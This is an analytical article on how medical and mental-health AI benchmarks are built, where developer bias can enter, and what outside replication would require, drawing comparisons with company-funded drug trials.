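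On all 60 basic cases, ChatGPT Health was right 80.0 per cent of the time and the six models averaged 81.8 per cent. This suggests that OpenAI's product was about as good at triage as other companies' models, although its worst error was serious.

The re-test does not produce a usable ranking because the leading model changed with the prompt format. Claude Opus came first with the original prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with the original wording and a free-form answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for first in the third format, and Claude Sonnet led in the last. With 60 cases, each score has a standard error of roughly four or five points, so chance could explain most of these changes in the lead. A company that wanted to publish a triage test could still have found a format in which its own model led.

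### How a high average can hide a missed emergency

OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, which has a whole theme on emergency referral. It may seem odd that a product with this background could tell someone with a severe asthma attack to wait a day. An invented rubric shows how a reply can make that mistake and still score well:

| Criterion | Points | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to go to the emergency department now | +10 | not met |
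| Lists signs that mean calling an ambulance | +8 | met |
| Explains how to use the inhaler in the meantime | +7 | met |
| Asks about earlier severe attacks | +5 | met |

The reply earns 20 of 30 points, or 0.67, but a triage test would count it as a failure. A rubric might also deduct 10 points for advising the user to wait, lowering the score to 0.33. Even then, such replies would barely lower the benchmark average if few of its conversations involved emergencies, just as few HealthBench conversations involve suicidal crisis.

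The 99.6 per cent safety rating that doctors gave ChatGPT for Clinicians also can't rule out a high failure rate in rare cases such as emergencies. About 28 of the 6,924 conversations were not rated safe. If 50 of the conversations had been emergencies and the product had missed half of them, those 25 failures would fit within the 28. There is no evidence that this happened, and ChatGPT for Clinicians is a different product from ChatGPT Health.

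ChatGPT Health also overstated the urgency of 65 per cent of the cases that patients could have managed at home, mostly by advising a routine appointment. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department would never understate urgency, but it would be useless to most patients and would fill hospitals with people who have minor illnesses. A triage test therefore has to report how often a model overstates urgency as well as how often it understates it, and a hospital has to decide how many unnecessary visits it would accept to avoid one missed emergency.

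A model's stated confidence doesn't help to identify dangerous replies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a similar four-level scale and asked each chatbot how sure it was. The chatbots undertriaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time. But they reported high confidence in 96 per cent of all their ratings, so it gave almost no information.

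Severity may also matter in conversations that are not strictly about triage. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) scored four chatbots' conversations with simulated teenagers against clinical guidelines. The chatbots covered more of the recommended content for teenagers with moderate symptoms than for those with severe symptoms. An average over both groups would overstate how much they covered for the teenagers who most needed help.

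### Transluce's simulated users in crisis

Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the largest outside test of AI models in mental health on 31 August 2026. The test covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult. One model played the user and the model under test replied over many turns, producing more than 50,000 conversations in total. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user to reach human support. More than 30 clinical experts helped to define and validate the behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the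 other seven are more exploratory.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2 to 36 per cent. Transluce also found almost no cases in which the newest models endorsed suicide or helped with it. Many of the simulated users were edge cases, so these are not rates for ordinary use, but the older and newer models can be compared because they were tested with the same users. The results support OpenAI's general claim that its models have become safer in such conversations, and show that competitors' models have too.

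Many of the remaining failures occurred when a user presented the crisis as a task. Recent models still wrote a story about a suicide when the details suggested that the suicide was the user's own, and some helped to write farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), replies increasingly combined harmful help with advice to seek support. Such a reply could score quite well on a rubric that gives points for mentioning a helpline, unless another criterion penalised the note.

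Scale AI asked 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors to write 718 conversations and tested 25 models on them. In about 35 per cent of the conversations, the models recognised the distress but did not offer useful resources such as a crisis line, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which draws on a report in *TIME*. Transluce found that newer models direct people to human support much more often than older ones did. Both results can be true, because models can improve a great deal and still fail to offer useful resources in a third of conversations.

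Transluce's results provide little evidence about whether OpenAI leads. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the Chinese models did worse overall, reinforcing delusions more often and rarely directing users to people who could help. The order of the American companies could depend on which of the 14 behaviours a reader cares about most. The evaluation also provides no check on the MentalHealthBench ranking, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after July.

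A smaller study suggests that a model's developer is a poor guide to its safety. Psychologists and psychiatrists in New York and London tested five models with a simulated user who came to believe the world was a computer simulation. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, they placed OpenAI's GPT-4o in a high-risk group with Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, but not OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 Instant or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

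### What the developers gave Transluce

OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real ones. This partly answers OpenAI's complaint about the triage study, and no outside group could have made this improvement without the companies' help.

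OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that developers use. Most outside tests, including the Macquarie one, use the developers' version because a program can send it thousands of messages. Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners with crisis resources. This finding makes tests of the developers' version a more credible guide to how the apps behave. Only a test of the app itself, however, can reveal a fault in the banners like the one in ChatGPT Health.

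Transluce relied on the companies to search real conversations that it never saw, so it can't tell whether their search missed an important kind of user. The patterns came only from conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. If people talk differently to Gemini or DeepSeek, the simulated users are less realistic for those models, though it is hard to guess whether this would raise or lower their scores.

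Transluce handles this mainly through disclosure. It published a template of the legal agreement it signed with the three companies, which shows what rights the companies had. It also published a statement about its independence and access that follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It released a dataset on how people use ChatGPT and Claude, along with the transcripts, the behaviour rubrics and more than a million judging results, so anyone who distrusts its judges can regrade the conversations.

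### MedHELM and the claim to first place

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, it said its models also rank at the top of two outside benchmarks, MedHELM and Medmarks, according to The Decoder.

MedHELM comes from Stanford University, with co-authors from Microsoft. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* explains the motive by citing a review in which only 5 per cent of evaluations of medical models used real patient data. The team listed 121 tasks in medical practice and collected 37 evaluations to cover the main groups. A jury of several models checks each open-ended answer against criteria that experts defined.

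The leaderboard ranks models by their mean win rate. For *M* models and *B* evaluations, with *s* as a model's score on one evaluation, the win rate of model *i* is

$$W_i = \frac{1}{B\,(M-1)} \sum_{b} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[s_{ib} > s_{jb}\right]$$

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Tasks with MedHELM* reports that DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did best in the first comparison of nine models, with win rates of 66 per cent. A model with that win rate beats about five of the eight others on a typical evaluation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved comparable results at a lower cost.

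Win rates let evaluations with different scales count equally, but they ignore the size of each win. Suppose model A scores 71 on three evaluations and 40 on a fourth, while model B scores 70 on the first three and 80 on the fourth. A ranks first with a win rate of 75 per cent, although B's average is more than nine points higher. If the fourth evaluation tests recognising emergencies, A would be a bad choice for a hospital. Because win rates leave out the margins, they also can't show how much of OpenAI's lead on its own benchmarks comes from having built them.

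The nine models in that comparison are now old, so it can't settle how OpenAI's current models compare with their rivals. OpenAI's April 2026 statement is more recent, but it describes the leaderboard as it stood before several of the models discussed here came out. In February, the order was uncertain enough that the drug company Roche asked forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026) who would lead at the end of May. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation explains how to download the results behind version 2.0.0 of the leaderboard, so readers need not rely on OpenAI's account.

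The two suites are also not entirely separate from OpenAI. *Medmarks* includes HealthBench, so OpenAI's benchmark contributes to the evidence that OpenAI cites as independent. Nigam Shah, senior author on the *MedHELM* paper (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), planned to add HealthBench to that suite too. The rankings could still be right, but a fair check would leave HealthBench out and see whether OpenAI's models still came first.

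### What outside testers stand to gain

Microsoft took part in MedHELM and is a major investor in OpenAI, which is a reason not to call MedHELM disinterested, even though it is an outside test. Bias would be hard to introduce into 37 evaluations and a public leaderboard, and the first results, in which a DeepSeek model matched OpenAI's best, don't suggest any.

Companies that sell evaluation or training data have a more direct interest. Mpathic tests chatbots in long conversations with trained psychologists, and leading AI companies pay it for advice on their models' behaviour, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Finding that chatbots miss subtle signs of risk helps Mpathic sell that advice, but it could lose a client by publishing a very harsh report on one company. Scale AI is in a similar position because a company that does poorly on its test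 might then buy its training data. These incentives work in opposite directions, so one can't assume that such testers are always too harsh or always too lenient.

A nonprofit has interests as well. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* asks for donations and describes the organisation's own tool for analysing AI systems. Notable findings help Transluce raise money, and good relations with developers help it get data for future tests. One of its advisers, Percy Liang, also co-wrote MedHELM, so two apparently separate outside tests can share people.

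Academic researchers usually sell nothing to AI companies, but they gain attention from striking results. "More than half of emergencies" spread much further than "mostly one asthma case" would have. Ramaswamy and colleagues limited the damage by releasing every prompt and response, which within months let the Macquarie group trace the percentage to four cases.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form on which evaluators would state their conflicts of interest, how they were chosen, what they were paid and how much access they had. Payment and access are particularly useful to know together because a tester with no ties to a developer may lack usage data or access to the app, while one with excellent access usually needs the developer's permission to keep it.

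## What an outside replication would require

Transluce used its own simulated users, criteria and judges, so its results can't show whether any part of OpenAI's benchmarks favours OpenAI. If its test and OpenAI's ranked the same models differently, the cause could be the cases, the criteria or the grader. To find out which, outsiders have to change one part of the benchmark at a time, which is possible only if the developer has released enough material.

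### Five levels of replication

Replications differ in how much of the developer's work they replace. Those further down this table usually cost more.

| Level | What outsiders do | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regrading | Grade the developer's published replies again, with other models and with physicians | The grader may favour some models |
| 2. Rerunning | Run the same models on the same cases | The settings, luck or an error may have changed the scores |
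| 3. New criteria | Have independent experts write new criteria for the same cases | The criteria may reward the developer's idea of a good answer |
| 4. New cases | Draw fresh cases and keep them unpublished | The cases may suit the developer's model, or a model may have trained on them |
| 5. Outcomes | Compare scores with what happens to patients or clients | A higher score may not mean better care |

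Regrading requires the fewest resources of any check. The replies stay the same, so if one model's lead over another changes and the change persists when the grading is repeated, it has to come from the grader. Outsiders need to regrade replies from at least two models. *MDIA* reports that TietAI's diagnostic system scored 62.7 on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the grader and about 3 points more with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system runs on Gemini models, so the grader could be favoring its own model family. It could also be lenient toward all models, since another Gemini model was the most lenient of the three graders in *HealthBench-Psych*. Grading GPT-5.4's replies with both graders would help distinguish these explanations, because general leniency should raise both systems' scores by a similar amount.

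The clearest successful replication so far came from rerunning a model. *HealthBench-Psych* ran GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard and got a score of 0.157, compared with OpenAI's published score of 0.16. OpenAI's public data and code were evidently enough to reproduce this score. The same check on a rival's model would be more informative, because a developer has less reason to look for the settings at which a rival's model does best.

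Reruns also show how much scores depend on choices that results tables seldom include. In HealthBench Professional, 115 of the 525 cases contain a follow-up message from the user. In one, the user asks about a diet and then asks for a table of permitted foods. TietAI's test program at first sent the system only the last message, so the system received the request for a table without the question about the diet. Sending the whole conversation raised the system's score by 5.0 points with one grader and 6.3 with another. Nearly all of the gain came from those 115 cases, 22 per cent of the total, so their average score must have risen by more than 20 points.

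*MDIA* attributes the default of using only the last message to OpenAI's scoring code and says that OpenAI has not documented what it did for ChatGPT for Clinicians. It seems unlikely that OpenAI dropped the earlier messages, because *HealthBench-Psych* used whole conversations and matched OpenAI's score almost exactly, at least on the original benchmark.

How to score refusals is another such choice. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer 10 of the 610 mental health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych*. When the team graded the refusals as replies, Claude scored 62.0 and came third. When the team excluded them, Claude scored 63.1, above the 62.7 of Kimi K2.6, which had come first. The difference is within the margin of error, but a company could have based a headline on either result.

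Someone other than the developer should recruit, pay and instruct the experts who write any new criteria, and the experts should write them before seeing any model's replies. Ideally, one group of experts would follow the developer's instructions and a second would follow instructions from another source, such as a medical college. If the developer's model led by much more under the first group's criteria, the instructions would be the likely cause.

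OpenAI may already have useful data for MentalHealthBench, because two specialists independently drafted criteria for each conversation. Scoring the models separately with each specialist's draft would show how much the results depend on who wrote the criteria. It would not show the effect of OpenAI's instructions, because both specialists took part in OpenAI's project.

New cases should come from a source with no link to the models being compared. For example, the OpenEvidence questions that Ansari and colleagues used don't rely on conversations with ChatGPT. Once a set has been used, though, later models may have seen it in training. Pombal and colleagues reduced this risk in their programming test by using only problems dated after 4 January 2025. A medical test could likewise use cases written after the newest model's training ended.

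Outcomes are much harder to measure, because serious harm is rare. Suppose doctors who use model A make a harmful error with 2 per cent of patients and doctors who use model B with 1.5 per cent. A randomised trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomised whole clinics would need more, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. Both companies would probably have replaced their models by the time the trial ended. Its main value would be to show whether a gap in benchmark scores predicts a gap in care, which would help people interpret later models' scores.

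Asking users what they think of the replies costs less, but it can show only whether a reply seems helpful, not whether the person who received it was better a month later. For MentalHealthBench, OpenAI consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations, according to Diario TI.

### A crossed design

To separate the parts of a benchmark, outsiders would need two versions of each part, one from the developer and one from themselves, and would test every combination. This is a crossed design. Cases, criteria and graders give eight combinations, and the result of interest in each is the lead of the builder's model over a rival. The leads in this example are invented:

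| Cases | Criteria | Grader | Lead of the builder's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's | Builder's | Builder's | 4 |
| Builder's | Builder's | Outside | 2 |
| Builder's | Outside | Builder's | 1 |
| Builder's | Outside | Outside | 0 |
| Outside | Builder's | Builder's | 5 |
| Outside | Builder's | Outside | 3 |
| Outside | Outside | Builder's | 2 |
| Outside | Outside | Outside | 1 |

The first row is the published benchmark and the last is a wholly independent one. The builder's lead falls from four points to one, so its home advantage is three points. To find the grader's contribution, compare each pair of rows that differ only in the grader and average the four differences. If *L(c, r, g)* is the lead with cases *c*, criteria *r* and grader *g*, then

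$$E_{\text{grader}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c,\,r}\left[L(c, r, \text{builder}) - L(c, r, \text{outside})\right]$$

The differences are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the builder's grader adds 1.5 points on average. The same calculation gives +2.5 points for the builder's criteria and −1 for its cases, perhaps because the builder selected cases that its own model had failed. These effects add up to the three points.

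Changing only one part of the benchmark could mislead an outsider. Someone who drew new cases but kept the builder's criteria and grader would see the builder's lead grow from four points to five, and might conclude that the benchmark was unfair to its builder. If they replaced only the grader, the lead would fall from four points to two, and they might attribute those two points to the builder's grader. But that grader adds only one point when used with the outsiders' criteria. Its effect could be larger with the builder's criteria if those were vaguer and left more room for interpretation.

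The grader's effect can be measured fairly precisely because all the graders score the same replies. The effect of the cases is much harder to measure because the two sets contain different patients and questions. Under the assumptions used earlier for HealthBench Professional (a standard deviation of 35 points and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores), measuring it to within one point would take nearly 10,000 cases of each kind. With 525 of each, the margin is about four points. A small replication should therefore concentrate on the grader and the criteria, and should not claim to have shown that the cases have no effect.

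The rows that combine outside cases with the developer's criteria need the developer's help, since its experts would have to write criteria for cases they had never seen. If the developer declined, new experts could follow its written instructions, if it had published them. Without the developer's help or published instructions, six of the eight combinations remain. They still allow a useful analysis, but not a test of whether the developer's criteria work differently on other people's cases.

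Researchers have so far carried out only part of this design. Pombal and colleagues, Ansari and colleagues and the *HealthBench-Psych* team all varied the grader, but none of them compared criteria from the developer's experts with criteria from independent experts.

### What the developer has to release

| Material | Needed for | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply from every model tested | Regrading | A new grader has to see the same text |
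| The grader's verdict on each criterion | Regrading | A total score can hide errors that favour one model |
| Model versions, dates, effort settings, prompts and tools | Rerunning | Small differences in set-up can change the ranking |
| Instructions to the experts, and how the developer chose and paid them | New criteria | Instructions affect every case in the same way |
| A selection log, with the reason for keeping or dropping each candidate | New cases | The filter may favour or penalise one model |
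| The discarded cases, or a random sample of them | New cases | Outsiders can test what the filter removed |
| Records of which version users had, and when | Outcomes | A change in care has to be matched to the right model |

Pay belongs on this list because it can affect the criteria. Experts paid per criterion have a reason to write many, which favours models that mention everything. If they earn a bonus for making a particular model fail, they will look hard for that model's weaknesses. There is no evidence that OpenAI used either arrangement.

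OpenAI released HealthBench Professional's 525 cases, their criteria and the scoring procedure, which is enough for others to run their own models on it. It outlined how it selected the cases but has not published the 14,554 candidates it did not use. The results for ChatGPT for Clinicians are harder to check. *MDIA* reports that OpenAI published no confidence interval for them, so TietAI could not test whether its own 3.7-point lead over the product was significant. TietAI could have calculated an interval from the product's score on each case, so those scores, and the verdicts behind them, were apparently not available.

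OpenAI published a paper on MentalHealthBench and described the benchmark as open. Diario TI, summarizing the technical report, also calls the test set open and expects it to help people make reproducible comparisons. Its summary includes the grader's name and the number of replies per model, but doesn't mention any release of the replies or the grader's verdicts. Without them, anyone checking whether GPT-5.6 Sol's grading explains GPT-6 Astra's 4.9-point lead would first have to generate new replies from both models.

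Rerunning both benchmarks seems easier than regrading them, although regrading should cost less. OpenAI could make regrading easier by publishing files it must already have. The 42,096 verdicts on Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

The *HealthBench-Psych* team, an outside group, made a fuller release that included its models' replies, all the grades and the analysis code. It also included a record of each run, with the model versions, settings, prompts, spending and errors. Anyone who distrusts the team's three graders can add a fourth without paying for new replies. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* calls for reproducible analyses with version numbers, because the models, the graders and the settings in which people use the models all change.

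### What gets in the way

Companies withdraw some models before outsiders can check them. Transluce could test GPT-4o and other older models only through the API, the interface for software developers, because the companies had removed them from their chatbot apps. It warns that the models may have behaved differently in the apps, which had their own safeguards. A product such as ChatGPT for Clinicians is even harder to reproduce, because OpenAI can change the product's search tools or hidden instructions while keeping the same name.

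Developers should release the tested models' replies first, because nobody can recreate them once the product no longer exists. A company can still publish its expert instructions or selection log years later. Models used as graders also get retired. *HealthBench-Psych* could still use GPT-4.1 as a grader in August 2026, but once OpenAI retires that model, new HealthBench scores will no longer be strictly comparable with the old ones.

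Expert time is the largest expense. In a crossed design with 525 old and 525 new cases, outsiders would need one new rubric for each old case and two for each new one, or 1,575 in all. If writing and reviewing a rubric takes two hours at $150 an hour, the rubrics would cost about $470,000. That is a lot for a university department, though much less than a drug trial. The model runs would probably be a small part of the total cost.

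Privacy limits which cases anyone can publish. In HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*, Karan Singhal of OpenAI says the company used synthetic conversations to balance the benefits of releasing data against the privacy constraints of realistic data. Privacy is a good reason not to publish real chats, even without names, because a rare illness and a home town can be enough to identify someone. It is a much weaker reason to withhold replies to synthetic conversations, or a selection log, which can list case numbers, ratings and reasons without the conversations themselves.

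Terms of use can also prevent a replication. AI companies commonly forbid automated use of their consumer apps, so testing an app at scale requires either the company's permission or entering many prompts by hand. A company that gives permission can attach conditions, and a right to approve the results before publication would undermine the replication. Readers can judge such conditions only if the tester publishes them, as Transluce did.

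Public test cases also become less useful over time as they leak into training data. Outsiders can check for leakage by giving the same models public and fresh cases of similar difficulty. If all the models scored two points lower on the fresh cases, those cases would probably just be harder. If one model scored eight points lower while the others scored two points lower, it might well have been trained on the public cases.

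### What company-funded drug trials can teach

Medical companies have long tested their own products. The best summary of that experience is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

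| Finding, in company-funded compared with other studies | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 per cent of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 per cent of the company-funded studies did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion. The last row suggests that descriptions of results in company-funded studies were also more favourable than the results justified, which is a reason to read a benchmark's tables before its press release.

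Ordinary quality checks did not explain the gap. Company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most checks, and better on blinding. A company can run a careful trial and still influence the result by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's. It may also have chosen to test drugs that were likely to work, so the review does not prove that sponsorship caused the favourable results. Similarly, an AI developer's model may come out ahead because the developer ran a rival's model at a low effort setting, or because its own model is the best.

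Comparisons between rival products are even more like a leaderboard. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 per cent of the trials sponsored by a drug company. The paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, lists three results that can't easily all be true.

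Unpublished trials caused a separate problem. Turner and colleagues (2008) used files from the American drug regulator to trace 74 trials of antidepressants. Of the published trials, 94 per cent appeared positive, whereas the regulator judged 51 per cent of all 74 to be positive. They could find the unpublished trials only because companies had to register their trials with the regulator before seeing the results.

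Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not in a public register from the start. Registration seems to change results as well as reveal gaps. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials with American public funding. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when investigators had to register their trials and state the main outcome in advance, only two did. Treatment had also improved by then, which makes further gains harder to find, so registration may explain only part of the fall. These publicly funded trials show that companies aren't the only ones who benefit from choosing an outcome afterwards.

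A register of benchmarks could work in a similar way. Before testing, a developer would list the models, settings, grader and main score, and would promise to publish whatever it found. But this would be much easier to evade than registration of a large drug trial, which is slow and hard to hide. A developer can run a benchmark privately, see which model scores best and then register it. Registration would be convincing only if the developer didn't have the cases yet, for example because someone else was holding them.

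Developers could also pay into a common fund and let a medical research council choose who does the replications. Italy's medicines agency has funded independent trials with a levy of 5 per cent on what drug companies spend on promotion. The companies pay, but they don't choose the researchers or the questions. OpenAI's current research grants are less independent. *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the company's offer of 5 million dollars for research on teenagers and generative AI, with awards of up to 1 million. OpenAI will assess proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI companies or not. That is sensible, but researchers who hope for a second grant still have a reason to soften their criticism. Two grants of the maximum size would pay for about four crossed replications, so money on this scale is available.

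The comparison with drugs is imperfect, and some of the differences favour benchmarks. Repeating a drug trial takes years and exposes patients to risk, while rerunning HealthBench involves no patients. Readers can also inspect every criterion of an open benchmark, whereas most drug companies disclose less. However, developers may change a model after testing it, and they can train it to score well on the benchmark. Neither problem arises with a drug. A drug trial also measures what happens to patients, whereas even a perfect replication of HealthBench would only confirm how well a model writes replies, so it is more like repeating a laboratory test than repeating a trial.

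The Cochrane figures shouldn't be used to correct benchmark scores either. They come from a large number of trials by many companies, while the medical benchmarks discussed here are few and come mostly from OpenAI. No comparable review of developer-built benchmarks exists, and there are probably still too few to review.

### Who should hold the cases

Developers have sound reasons for keeping some material private. Publishing it could compromise patients' privacy and can make the test less useful. Conversations designed to draw out instructions for self-harm could also help people who want such instructions. These reasons apply mainly to the cases and criteria, and do little to justify withholding the experts' instructions, the model settings or a count of discarded cases.

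Keeping test cases private prevents leakage only if someone independent of the developers holds them. The 1,100 unpublished GDPval tasks, for example, could be used to check whether models have learned the public ones. But OpenAI holds them, so rivals have to trust that it has not trained its own models on similar material. An outside organisation could hold the cases, run every developer's models and publish all the scores on the same day.

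Attempts at outside replication have so far been partial. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) announces mPACT, a clinician-led test whose data only qualified users can access. On conversations about suicide risk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harm, but no model led on everything. Restricted access makes the test harder to train on, but it also keeps most readers from checking the scores. Because mpathic works directly with leading AI companies, those readers would want to know who qualifies for access and whether a company that scored badly can get the cases before the next round.

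Even an independent holder of the test cases has to send them to the developer's servers to test a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the developer could in principle store them. If the holder uses a closed model as the grader, that model's developer also receives the grading criteria. A contract can forbid storage, but outsiders can't easily verify compliance. It is safer to use each case for only one round of testing, publish it afterwards and write new cases for the next round. The holder can also keep the criteria private by running an openly available model on its own computers as the grader.

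Writing new cases for every round costs more than reusing old ones. As a cheaper compromise, the developer could build the benchmark and then give up control of part of it. Before testing any models, it would hand a random half of the cases to an outside holder and publish a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It would publish the other half as usual. If the developer's model led by five points on the public half and by one on the withheld half, and the samples were large enough to rule out chance, training on the public cases would be a plausible explanation. However, the split could not reveal a bias in the criteria or selection rules, because both halves would share them.
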